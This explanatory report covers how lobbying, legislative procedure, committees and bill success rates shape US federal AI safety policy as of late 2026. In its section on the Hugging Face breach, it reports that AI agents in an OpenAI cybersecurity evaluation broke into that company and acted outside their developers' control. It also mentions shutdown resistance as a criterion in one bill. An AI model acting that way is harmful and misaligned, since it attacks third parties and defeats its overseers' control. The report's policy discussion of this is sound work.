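# How lobbying, fundraising and the legislative process shape federal AI safety policy in the United States

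## How federal AI policy is made

Federal AI policy in the United States consists of the laws, spending decisions, agency rules, presidential orders and voluntary agreements through which the national government tries to steer artificial intelligence. Congress, the president and the executive agencies each make part of it. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups try to shape it by hiring lobbyists, offering officials expertise and draft text, and putting money into elections. Much of the recent debate is about whether federal law should require *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to guard against serious harm. Bills usually identify these companies by the amount of computation they use in training.

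As of early December 2026, no general federal statute regulates AI safety, although members of both parties have introduced bills that would, and some states have passed their own laws. Existing federal policy is a mixture of narrower and weaker instruments, so when people claim that someone has won or blocked federal AI regulation, the truth of the claim depends on which instrument they mean.

### The forms a policy can take

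| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | House and Senate, in identical text, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto | Anyone the text covers, companies included | Another statute, or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution |
| Appropriation | The same bodies by the same route | Agencies: it fixes what they may spend, and on what | Usually the end of the fiscal year |
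| Agency rule | An agency, under power that a statute gives it | Whoever the statute lets the agency regulate | A new rule, a statute or a court |
| Executive order | The president | Mostly federal agencies | An order from the same president or a later one |
| Voluntary agreement | The White House or an agency, together with companies | Nobody, in the sense of a duty a court would enforce | Any party's decision to stop |

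Federal AI policy depends partly on appropriations, because agencies need money to carry it out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models, needs staff and computing power to do so. A law requiring CAISI to test every frontier model would change little if Congress provided no money for the testing.

Agency rules bind companies as firmly as statutes while they are in force, but agencies can issue and rescind them without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, in its final weeks, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced AI chips and controlled exports of the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of the most advanced models. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Its Commerce Department then formally rescinded it in an interim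 final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and in the same document imposed new controls on data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Executive orders are faster still, but weaker. An order has the force of law only where it rests on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. A president who wants to make a private company audit its models needs an existing statute that allows it. Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power, the Congressional Research Service notes, and a later president can generally revoke any order. Joe Biden revoked major Trump policies this way on his first day in office in 2021. An order also doesn't guarantee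 a result. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an order that Barack Obama signed in his first week in office. His administration presented it as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which stayed open.

Voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, depend on the parties' goodwill and fear of embarrassment.

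### From introduction to signature

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, although the idea and the wording may come from outside Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual sequence of steps and notes that many bills do not follow it.

After a bill is introduced in the House, the Speaker, on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to every committee whose subjects it touches and names one of them as primary. The Senate almost always refers a bill only to the committee responsible for its main subject. A bill normally needs the approval of these *committees of jurisdiction*. Each committee receives far more bills than it can consider, and its chair chooses which ones get attention.

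A committee may hold a hearing on a bill, where agencies, companies and advocacy groups testify, but no rule requires one. The important step is the *markup*, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority, so a scheduled markup is a much better sign than a hearing that the bill will advance. Committees may hold hearings mainly to get attention.

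The House and Senate then follow different procedures. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. They can bring up a bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. They can also have the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, write a special rule for the bill. Adopting the special rule and passing the bill each take only a simple majority, so a united majority party can pass a bill without minority votes.

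A simple majority of senators often cannot bring a bill to a final vote, because most Senate debate has no time limit. Opponents can block the vote by prolonging debate, or threatening to, a tactic called the *filibuster*. To end debate, at least 16 senators sign a *cloture* motion. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and it needs three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 votes. If it succeeds, senators have at most 30 more hours on the bill, which can then pass by a simple majority. A bill can need 60 votes twice, once to take it up and once to end debate before final passage. Senators often skip these steps by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Nominations need only a simple majority, as do certain tax and spending bills under a special budget procedure called *reconciliation*.

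If the two chambers pass a bill in different forms, they must next reconcile their texts, a step unrelated to the procedure described above. One chamber may accept the other's version, the two may send amendments back and forth, or they may appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single text that neither can then amend. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Congress rarely overrides a veto, so it usually has to accommodate the president's position while writing the bill.

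The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill from late 2026, shows several of these steps. It speeds up federal permits for energy and construction projects and orders the federal electricity regulator to protect households from the power costs of data centers. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others introduced it in September. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over* (Lott, 2026) describes the later steps. The Senate passed an amended text on 19 November, 62 to 33. The House procedural vote was 213 to 210, nearly along party lines, and one Republican never got a vote on an amendment against the seizure of private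 land. The House then accepted the Senate's text on 1 December, 249 to 176, and the White House indicated that Trump would sign it. The bill also includes an unrelated change to how the tax agency treats damages paid to survivors of sexual assault.

Proposals are often attached to other bills in this way, because floor time is scarce and bills expire. A bill that has not become law when its two-year Congress ends is dead, and its sponsor has to start again. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members with a proposal that cannot win floor time alone look for a *must-pass bill* to attach it to, which is a bill that nearly everybody expects Congress to enact because failure would have serious consequences. The best-known is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Opponents of an attached proposal have to get it removed before the vote or vote against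 the whole package.

A *preemption* clause, which makes federal law displace state law, can matter as much as everything else in an AI bill. Broad preemption stops states from regulating a subject at all. *Floor preemption* sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. A bill that combined light federal duties with broad preemption could leave frontier developers with fewer obligations than before, even though it would be recorded as AI safety legislation.

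### What counts as an AI safety proposal

An *AI safety proposal* is a proposed law, rule or agreement meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. The 119th Congress produced a wide range of these proposals, and Crowell & Moring describes the main ones.

The most developed bipartisan attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the order could cover internal use, it could apply to a model that a company had never released. Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, has since been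 rewriting the bill. The new version would preempt only weaker state laws and would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarize in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The bill's reach would depend heavily on whether a model has to meet one of these criteria or all of them,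 since AI companies already use their models to speed up research.

Other proposals each rely on a single mechanism. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a federal process for testing and verifying models. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write standards for the secure use of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make those who build and run agents liable in court when the agents hack someone.

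Many AI bills fall outside the definition. Bills on data centers' electricity costs or on retraining displaced workers address effects of AI, but not the danger of the systems themselves. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children, is a closer case. It concerns serious harm, but it regulates what one kind of product may offer to minors, and a company could comply fully without changing how it trains or tests a frontier model.

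### Why chip export controls are a disputed case

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The Commerce Department can require a license to sell these chips abroad. People disagree about whether such export controls are AI safety policy.

People who support chip export controls on safety grounds argue that chips are the one ingredient of advanced AI that a government can count. Fewer chips in China would mean fewer organizations able to build dangerous systems and perhaps less pressure on American companies to race, and chips with a known location would help inspectors check a future agreement on limits. A second motive is national security. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that critics in both parties worry Beijing could use Nvidia's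 H200 chips to strengthen its military. That worry would remain even if the models themselves were perfectly safe. A third motive is to help American AI companies build faster, which the GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have done by giving American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

Opponents of the export controls reply that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its rival Huawei a protected home market to grow in. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article that favors the controls, calls this the strongest argument against them. This argument also weakens the safety case for the controls, because they give Washington leverage only while China cannot make enough good chips of its own.

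Concern about China led the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to support chip restrictions and oppose a moratorium on AI development. In September 2026 he rejected any moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China" (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026), and said that AI companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. In November he backed adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. A member's vote for chip controls is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote on mandatory audits.

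Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the NDAA and had secured the last committee chair's consent they needed. Congress had not yet passed the package. If it does, federal statute will restrict who may buy American AI chips but will still not require American developers to test a model before releasing it.

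### The actors

- Members of Congress introduce bills and vote on them; more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026.
- Committee staff draft and negotiate most of the text on which members vote.
- Agencies, above all the Commerce Department, write rules, grant export licenses and test models.
- AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would have to obey most AI safety proposals, and lobby for some and against others.
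- Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD have their largest stake in export rules.
- Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, often on positions that no single member wants to defend alone.
- Safety groups are nonprofits that research, publicize and lobby for measures against serious harm from AI.
- Donors pay for advocacy groups and, through legally separate channels, for election campaigns.

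### The position in December 2026

Republicans hold the White House and, until 3 January 2027, both chambers of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, by Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They took nine Senate seats from Republicans, the Democrats' best midterm result in that chamber since 1958, according to The New Indian Express' *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who in September called for immediate congressional action on AI, is in line to become Speaker.

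The new Democratic majority in the House will chair every House committee, set the chamber's agenda and issue subpoenas without needing Trump's consent, but it can't enact legislation without him unless Congress overrides his veto. House Democrats could pass a strict AI safety bill without Republican votes, but Senate Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Trump told the New York Times after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us". With every member voting, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to break with him. The permitting bill, which Trump praised as a historic bipartisan victory, fell short of two-thirds in both chambers.

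## Why most announced AI bills change little

In one week of March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, announced a bill to keep humans in charge of autonomous weapons and nuclear launches, and Senators Ted Budd and Andy Kim introduced one to open up government datasets for training American AI models. Nextgov's roundup *Tech bills of the week* (2026) included both. Most bills go no further than announcements like these, which make news because they look like the beginning of a law.

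### How often a bill becomes law

The Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in Congress, tallies what each chamber did in a session. Its *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) covers 2023, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) covers 2024. Together they cover the 118th Congress, the last complete one. A committee *reports* a bill when it votes to send the bill to the full chamber.

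| Stage | House bills | Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| A member introduced it | 10,556 | 5,646 |
| A committee of the same chamber reported it | 831 (7.9%) | 547 (9.7%) |
| The same chamber passed it | 660 (6.3%) | 275 (4.9%) |
| The other chamber passed it too | 178 (1.7%) | 95 (1.7%) |

Nearly all the bills in the last row became law. Committees reported 7.9% of the House bills introduced, the House passed 79% as many bills as committees reported, and the Senate passed 27% of those. Multiplying these rates (0.079 × 0.79 × 0.27) gives about 1.7%, so one House bill in 59 passed both chambers. The 79% is a ratio and not strictly a probability, because leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has reported, but this doesn't change the product. More than nine bills in ten stop at the committee stage.

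Other recent Congresses look similar. *US Congress Legislature*, a page from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, counts 365 completed measures out of 17,823 (2.0%) in the 117th Congress and 275 out of 19,315 (1.4%) in the 118th. These totals include resolutions that could never become law, which lowers the percentages slightly. LegiScan's count for the 119th Congress is lower so far, at 140 completed measures out of 19,835 (0.7%). The official list, the National Archives' *Public Laws*, had reached only number 149 by 23 November 2026.

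An AI safety bill probably has worse odds than these averages, because many of the bills that pass give nobody a reason to fight them. In 2026, for example, Congress lifted restrictions on a parcel of land in Paducah, Kentucky, renamed a trails center in Casper, Wyoming, and provided for a congressional time capsule. A bill that imposes audit requirements on some of the richest companies in the country will meet more resistance.

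### Bills enacted inside other bills

The rate of one in 59 counts only bills that became law under their own number, so it misses the large share of successful proposals that became law as provisions of other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) calls these bills *hitchhikers* and uses software to find them.

*Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a LegBranch article by three political scientists, describes their method as a kind of plagiarism detection. In an earlier study, they compared each section of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, with each section of every bill that had failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of matches. Many provisions had first appeared in Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the act. The act's bill number had belonged to a seven-page proposal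 on mortgage assistance for service personnel.

A study covering two decades found that about half of all the bills that became law did so as "hitchhikers", complete bills included in other bills. Counting hitchhikers doubles the number of members of Congress who had at least one of their bills enacted. The sponsors of hitchhikers are much more likely than the sponsors of standalone laws to belong to the minority party and to hold no leadership post. More Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own.

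If half of the bills that become law do so inside other bills, the true success rate is about twice the standalone rate. That raises the estimate for the 118th Congress from 1.7% to about 3.4%, or one bill in 30. The correction is rough because the one-half share comes from earlier Congresses, and the correction may now be too small. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, applied a similar method to 30 years of laws and found that more bills now become law inside other measures than alone.

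*Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) shows how fast the practice of passing bills inside larger packages has grown. Roughly 550 Senate bills per Congress got past the committee stage. Of these, 36 became law inside larger packages in the 2017–2018 Congress, and 102, or 18%, did in the 2021–2022 Congress. Another 29% became law alone in 2021–2022, so nearly half of the bills that got past committee were enacted in some form, compared with one in 30 of all bills introduced. Part of this difference exists because committees prefer to spend their time on bills that can pass. Even so, a committee's approval of an AI bill should raise a reader's estimate of its chances far more than its introduction does.

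Bills that pass the House often go no further. In each of the three Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied, between 56% and 61% of the House bills that reached the Senate died there without any Senate action, not even a hearing.

Packages also make a simple count of laws misleading. The 77 laws on the National Archives' list for 2026 fill 1,126 pages, and three of them, two spending packages and a housing act, take up 874 of those pages. In The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)*, GovTrack, a site that follows legislation, likewise judged Congress by its 1,976 pages of new law rather than by the number of bills.

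Hitchhiker counts can understate or overstate members' influence. Casas Salleras and colleagues counted only whole bills enacted within the same Congress, so they missed single provisions that survived and text that came back years later. Matching text also can't establish who persuaded whom. If five members introduce the same paragraph and it ends up in the defense bill, the software counts five successes, although four of them may have made no difference.

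### What an announcement changes

The effect of announcing a bill is the change it makes in the probability that a policy becomes law, multiplied by what that policy would do:

effect = (p₁ − p₀) × v

Here p₁ is the probability that the policy becomes law as part of any bill if the member makes the announcement, and p₀ is the probability if the member does not. The term v is the difference the policy would make once in force, such as the harm it would prevent.

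Any bill's expected effect depends on how much it changes a policy's chance of becoming law and how much that policy would achieve. In an invented example, mandatory audits of AI models already have a 5% chance of becoming law in the next Congress because two committees hold drafts, and a new bill raises the chance to 5.5%, an increase of half a percentage point. If amendments later halve what the audits would achieve, the bill's expected effect falls to 0.25% of what the original policy would have achieved. The effect can also be negative, for instance if the bill splits a coalition that had agreed on another text.

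p₁ usually barely differs from p₀ because no committee acts on the bill. The White House sent Congress a blueprint for AI legislation in March 2026, and The Center Square, a news service, later reported that no federal framework had made it out of committee in either chamber. Broad bills face an extra difficulty because they can be referred to several committees. The American Leadership in AI Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, went to seven House committees, according to a bill list kept by the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

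In other cases, most of the policy in an announced bill already existed. Lieu and Obernolte said their act was built from bills that other House members had already introduced. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the act also includes many of the nearly two dozen legislative proposals that a House task force on AI published in December 2024. Combining these proposals into one package with a sponsor from each party may improve their chances of passing.

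Congress is unlikely to enact several federal systems for testing frontier models, so each new testing bill's chance of passing comes partly from lowering the chances of the others. A sixth such bill could have a fair chance of becoming law and still barely raise the chance that Congress passes any testing bill.

How much a bill changes if it passes depends on amendments, money and enforcement. If a committee replaced the shutdown capability in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act with a duty to publish a shutdown plan, the act could pass under the same name and do much less. Bills also often provide no money for the work they require. One Senate bill on the American Action Forum's list, S. 4407, would order the National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect children and teenagers, and would have Congress's auditors evaluate the law, with no direct appropriation for either. That is normal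 for a bill outside the spending process, but it means the sponsors have to secure funding separately from passing the bill.

### Why members announce bills anyway

Members of Congress get some of the benefit of a bill as soon as they announce it, whatever happens to it later. In a Center for Effective Lawmaking working paper, Elizabeth Simas and colleagues studied how members claim credit. People in their survey experiments did not distinguish between a message that only took a position and one that described action and results. Members who get little enacted also claim credit at high rates. If voters respond to a press release about a bill much as they would to a law, members can get similar credit with far less work.

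Simas and colleagues also found essentially no relationship between how much credit members claim and how much their constituents approve of them, so winning votes is a poor explanation for the announcements on its own. Members may wrongly believe that announcements win votes. They may also be addressing a narrower audience, such as donors, reporters, advocacy groups and colleagues. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* noted that 100 members had joined one of the two AI caucuses, and predicted more AI bills as members tried to distinguish themselves before the 2026 midterm elections.

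Sponsoring a bill also gives a member standing on the issue. When leaders assemble a large package, they need people who know the subject and can say what would be acceptable, and a bill's sponsor is an obvious person to consult. The Niskanen Center's *We need to change how we evaluate* argues that influence now depends on being active behind the scenes and has little to do with advancing specific bills. On this view, a bill that never moves can still help its sponsor join the negotiations.

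*Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills*, which draws on its author's year of work on Capitol Hill, describes offices that often had to choose between taking credit for a policy and getting it passed. For example, a senator who lets a committee chair absorb her text into another bill improves its chances of passing but gets less public credit.

Some bills serve as bargaining positions. In another of the center's papers, Christian Fong and Nicolas Hernandez Florez study *cover bills*, which party leaders bring to a vote expecting them to fail. In two survey experiments, primary voters were more supportive of a member who compromised if the member had first voted for the more extreme bill. If the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence failed in a vote, a progressive Democrat who had supported it could more easily vote for mandatory audits a week later. This works only if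 leaders hold a vote on the first bill, and most bills never get one.

Members who mainly want their own bill enacted tend to write a more moderate one. Jesse Crosson, Alexander Furnas and Geoffrey Lorenz estimated the ideological position of 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2016, including many that died in committee. They found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones, and that effective lawmakers wrote bills closer to the middle of the chamber than their own preferences were. A bill far from the middle may still be sincere. Its sponsor may be trying to change what people will consider reasonable in five years, in which case its progress in the current Congress is the wrong way to judge it.

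### The AI bills of the 119th Congress

The American Action Forum's list contains at least 99 AI bills, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That figure is a minimum because such lists tend to miss AI provisions inside defense and spending bills, where a growing share of lawmaking happens, and they go out of date within weeks. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) states that it covers selected topics, not all AI legislation. Keyword searches, on the other hand, can count bills unrelated to AI. In March 2026, members of both chambers introduced a bill called AI/AN CAPTA, where AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native.

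The total is also a poor measure of safety legislation, because it counts bills on worker training, research and government purchasing along with bills on frontier models. Only a small share of the bills would place requirements on frontier developers.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provision | Last stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Mandatory federal evaluation of advanced models before deployment | Introduced, September 2025 |
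| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Introduced, June 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban on release and a pause in advanced development | Introduced, September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Ability to shut systems down | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Warner | Federal testing and verification | Introduced |
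| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer | Security standards for AI agents | Introduced |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act shows that a bill can have a high v and a low p. Sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, it would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. It would bar those who refuse from deploying their models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Few other bills have penalties on that scale, so v is large. Yet the bill has had senior sponsors from both parties for over a year and has not become law. Like the other five bills, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first, either alone or as part of another bill.

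AI bills with narrower aims have done better. The Federal Bar Association notes that an early bill against publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, became law (the Take It Down Act of May 2025). An earlier edition of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* records that the Consumer Safety Technology Act passed the House in July 2025. Despite the word "safety" in its title, that bill would place no duty on AI developers. It would set up a pilot program for the federal product safety agency to use AI in its own work.

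### The response to the Hugging Face breach

The second half of 2026 tests whether a shocking event changes these odds. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It was the kind of incident safety advocates had long predicted, in which AI systems act outside their developers' control.

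Members of Congress reacted mostly in public statements. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) describes the House Democrats' response. In August they asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the heads of AI companies to testify. On 16 September, 107 of them, led by Representatives Sam Liccardo, George Whitesides, Lieu and Trahan, wrote to Johnson asking him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead. Four members of the House AI Caucus also held a press conference that day to argue that voluntary self-audits by developers were not enough.

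The breach was only one cause of this activity. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries had called for urgent action on 13 September, after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jeffries wanted to "slow down the pace of development" and pointed out that AI companies' chief executives had recently acknowledged the need to do so.

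New bills also followed. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in September. The Hawley–Murphy bill on liability for agents that hack and Gottheimer's bill on agent security address failures much like the one at Hugging Face.

Congress enacted little of this. According to the National Archives, 47 bills became law between the breach and 23 November 2026, and none has AI in its title. A law can contain provisions that its title doesn't mention, as the research on hitchhikers shows, but these laws total only 142 pages. The two longest, a stopgap spending act and a sanctions act aimed at Russia and Iran, run to 24 pages each, and none of the others is longer than five. It would be hard to fit a system for auditing frontier models into so few pages.

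Congress was therefore still legislating after the breach, but on other subjects, including the chip export controls in the defense bill.

This test covers less than five months, with an election in the middle and the House away for much of the time. Large regulatory laws usually take longer than that to pass, even when they succeed. The test gives good reason to doubt that the announcements of autumn 2026 had a large immediate effect, but it doesn't show whether they will matter in 2027.

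### When prepared text matters

At the September press conference Trahan said, "We have legislative proposals ready. We just need the willpower to move them forward". That is close to how the political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run largely independently of each other:

- Problems, the conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about.
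- Policies, the proposals that specialists draft, criticize and revise over many years, often before anyone in power is interested.
- Politics, which includes elections, public mood and who controls the institutions.

A *policy window* opens when an event in the problem or political stream gives advocates a chance to push their proposal. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a program comes up for renewal, and others open because of a disaster or an election. They tend to close quickly, when attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough. There is seldom time to write a proposal from scratch, so people with a finished one have an advantage. Kingdon observed that advocates often keep a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

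On this account, the House in September 2026 had a problem and several proposed policies but lacked the political conditions for a vote, because the Speaker opposed a moratorium and controlled the calendar. Another bill would not have changed that. Democrats will control the calendar in both chambers from January 2027, which changes the prospects for a vote, but the filibuster and Trump's veto will remain obstacles.

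Prepared text can become law as part of a larger bill. One of the Affordable Care Act's major provisions, on transparency in nursing homes, came from a Republican-sponsored bill and years of bipartisan committee work. Members of both parties had already settled their disagreements over it, so leaders could insert it without reopening the argument. Much of the value of a prepared AI bill may likewise come from the work after the announcement, when staff, agencies and companies find its faults and the sponsors fix them.

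A car safety law from 1966 is stronger evidence that bills can have delayed effects. According to LegBranch, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a junior member of the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to give the federal government much more power over vehicle safety. It had 12 cosponsors but did not advance, and six months after its announcement it would have looked like a failure. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, had won a difficult reelection a few years before, and his staff were looking for an issue he could champion. Early the next year he introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and steered it into law.

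Volden and Wiseman find a similar pattern on a larger scale. Many bills that passed the House and cleared a Senate committee but died on the Senate floor became law in a later Congress. Estimates that track bills only to the end of one Congress, including the one-in-30 estimate above, therefore understate how often they eventually become law.

Such stories begin with a law and look backward for its source, so they leave out the thousands of dead bills from each Congress whose text nobody used again. It is also hard to know what Magnuson would have done without Ribicoff's draft. He had a staff and a committee, and he might have written a similar bill a few months later, in which case Ribicoff only sped up the process modestly.

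Announced bills can therefore have delayed effects, but these are probably concentrated in a few bills. A bill has the best chance of mattering later if few other workable drafts on the subject exist, it has been seriously negotiated, and someone who controls a committee or a must-pass bill wants it. With at least six safety bills already published, a seventh that repeats their main ideas would meet none of these conditions when announced. A bill could do better if it solved a problem the others left open, such as who would pay for audits or what happens when an auditor and a developer disagree.

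## Committees and their chairs

Most bills that die in committee do so because the chair never schedules a vote on them. A bill's chances therefore depend heavily on which chair receives it. Sponsors have some control over this, because the choice of committee depends on the bill's wording.

### How wording decides the referral

When a member introduces a bill, the parliamentarian compares its text with the subjects that the chamber's rules assign to each committee. The choice of committee depends mainly on which statute the bill would amend, which agency would carry it out and what companies would have to do. Neither chamber has a committee for AI, so AI bills go to committees set up for other purposes.

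| AI subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers, consumer protection | Energy and Commerce (Pallone) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Cantwell) |
| Research, technical standards, CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology (Lofgren) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Cantwell) |
| Liability, copyright, criminal law | Judiciary (Raskin) | Judiciary (Whitehouse) |
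| Chip export controls | Foreign Affairs (Meeks) | Banking (Warren) |
| Agreements with other countries | Foreign Affairs (Meeks) | Foreign Relations |
| AI in banking and securities trading | Financial Services (Waters) | Banking (Warren) |
| Military use | Armed Services (Smith) | Armed Services |
| Spy agencies, foreign theft of models | Intelligence (Himes) | Intelligence |
| Money for agencies | Appropriations | Appropriations |

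The Democrats named in brackets are likely to become chairs in January. Some are simply their committee's current senior Democrat, and no House chairmanship is official until the new Congress meets (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026).

In the House, a bill to write CAISI into statute goes to the Science Committee, which has approved one, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. In the Senate, such a bill would go to the Commerce Committee, which in 2024 considered a similar one for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Sponsors therefore need allies on two committees with different interests.

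When a House bill goes to several committees, each may act only on the parts within its jurisdiction. The Speaker can give the secondary committees a deadline, and chairs with a small stake often waive their turn in return for a letter confirming their jurisdiction. Without a waiver or a deadline, one chair can hold up the bill. If eight chairs each had an 80% chance of cooperating and decided independently, all eight would cooperate only 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). The real odds are better because chairs belong to the same party and talk to each other.

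Obernolte and Trahan faced this problem in June 2026, when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill could have gone to eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it by subject. The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to Energy and Commerce and, according to Saxena, was formally introduced on 23 July. By mid-September nothing from the package had reached the House floor, and Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a recombined bill. Splitting the draft let its easier parts advance, but it also separated the safety rules from popular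 provisions that might have helped them pass.

A bill's wording can change which committees it goes to. Suppose a member wants independent audits of frontier models. If the bill directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish developers who refuse an audit, it goes to Energy and Commerce in the House and to Commerce in the Senate. If it instead forbids the Defense Department to buy AI from developers who have not had an audit, it goes to the two Armed Services committees, which can put it in the NDAA, a must-pass bill they write. But a developer could then avoid audits by not selling to the military.

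Suppose the FTC version has a 2% chance of becoming law and the military version has an 8% chance, but the military version would prevent half as much harm. The military version then has twice the expected effect (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, against 0.02). The FTC version would be the better choice if the military version prevented less than a quarter as much harm.

Small additions to a bill can also send it to more committees, each with a chair who can delay it. A clause that let victims sue developers would bring in the House Judiciary Committee, and a tax credit for audit costs would bring in Ways and Means, the tax committee.

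### How a chair stops a bill, and the ways round

A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the schedule, without arguing against it or making colleagues vote on it. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a bill stalled because the chair opposed it or because its supporters never had the votes. A majority of a House committee can force a meeting over the chair's objection, but members seldom try because they depend on the chair for their own bills.

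The best-known way around a House chair is the *discharge petition*. Once a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee, any member can file a petition, and if 218 members sign it, the House can vote to take the bill away from the committee. The Congressional Research Service counted 563 petitions from 1931 to 2002. Supporters collected enough signatures for 47, the House passed 19 of the measures, and two became law.

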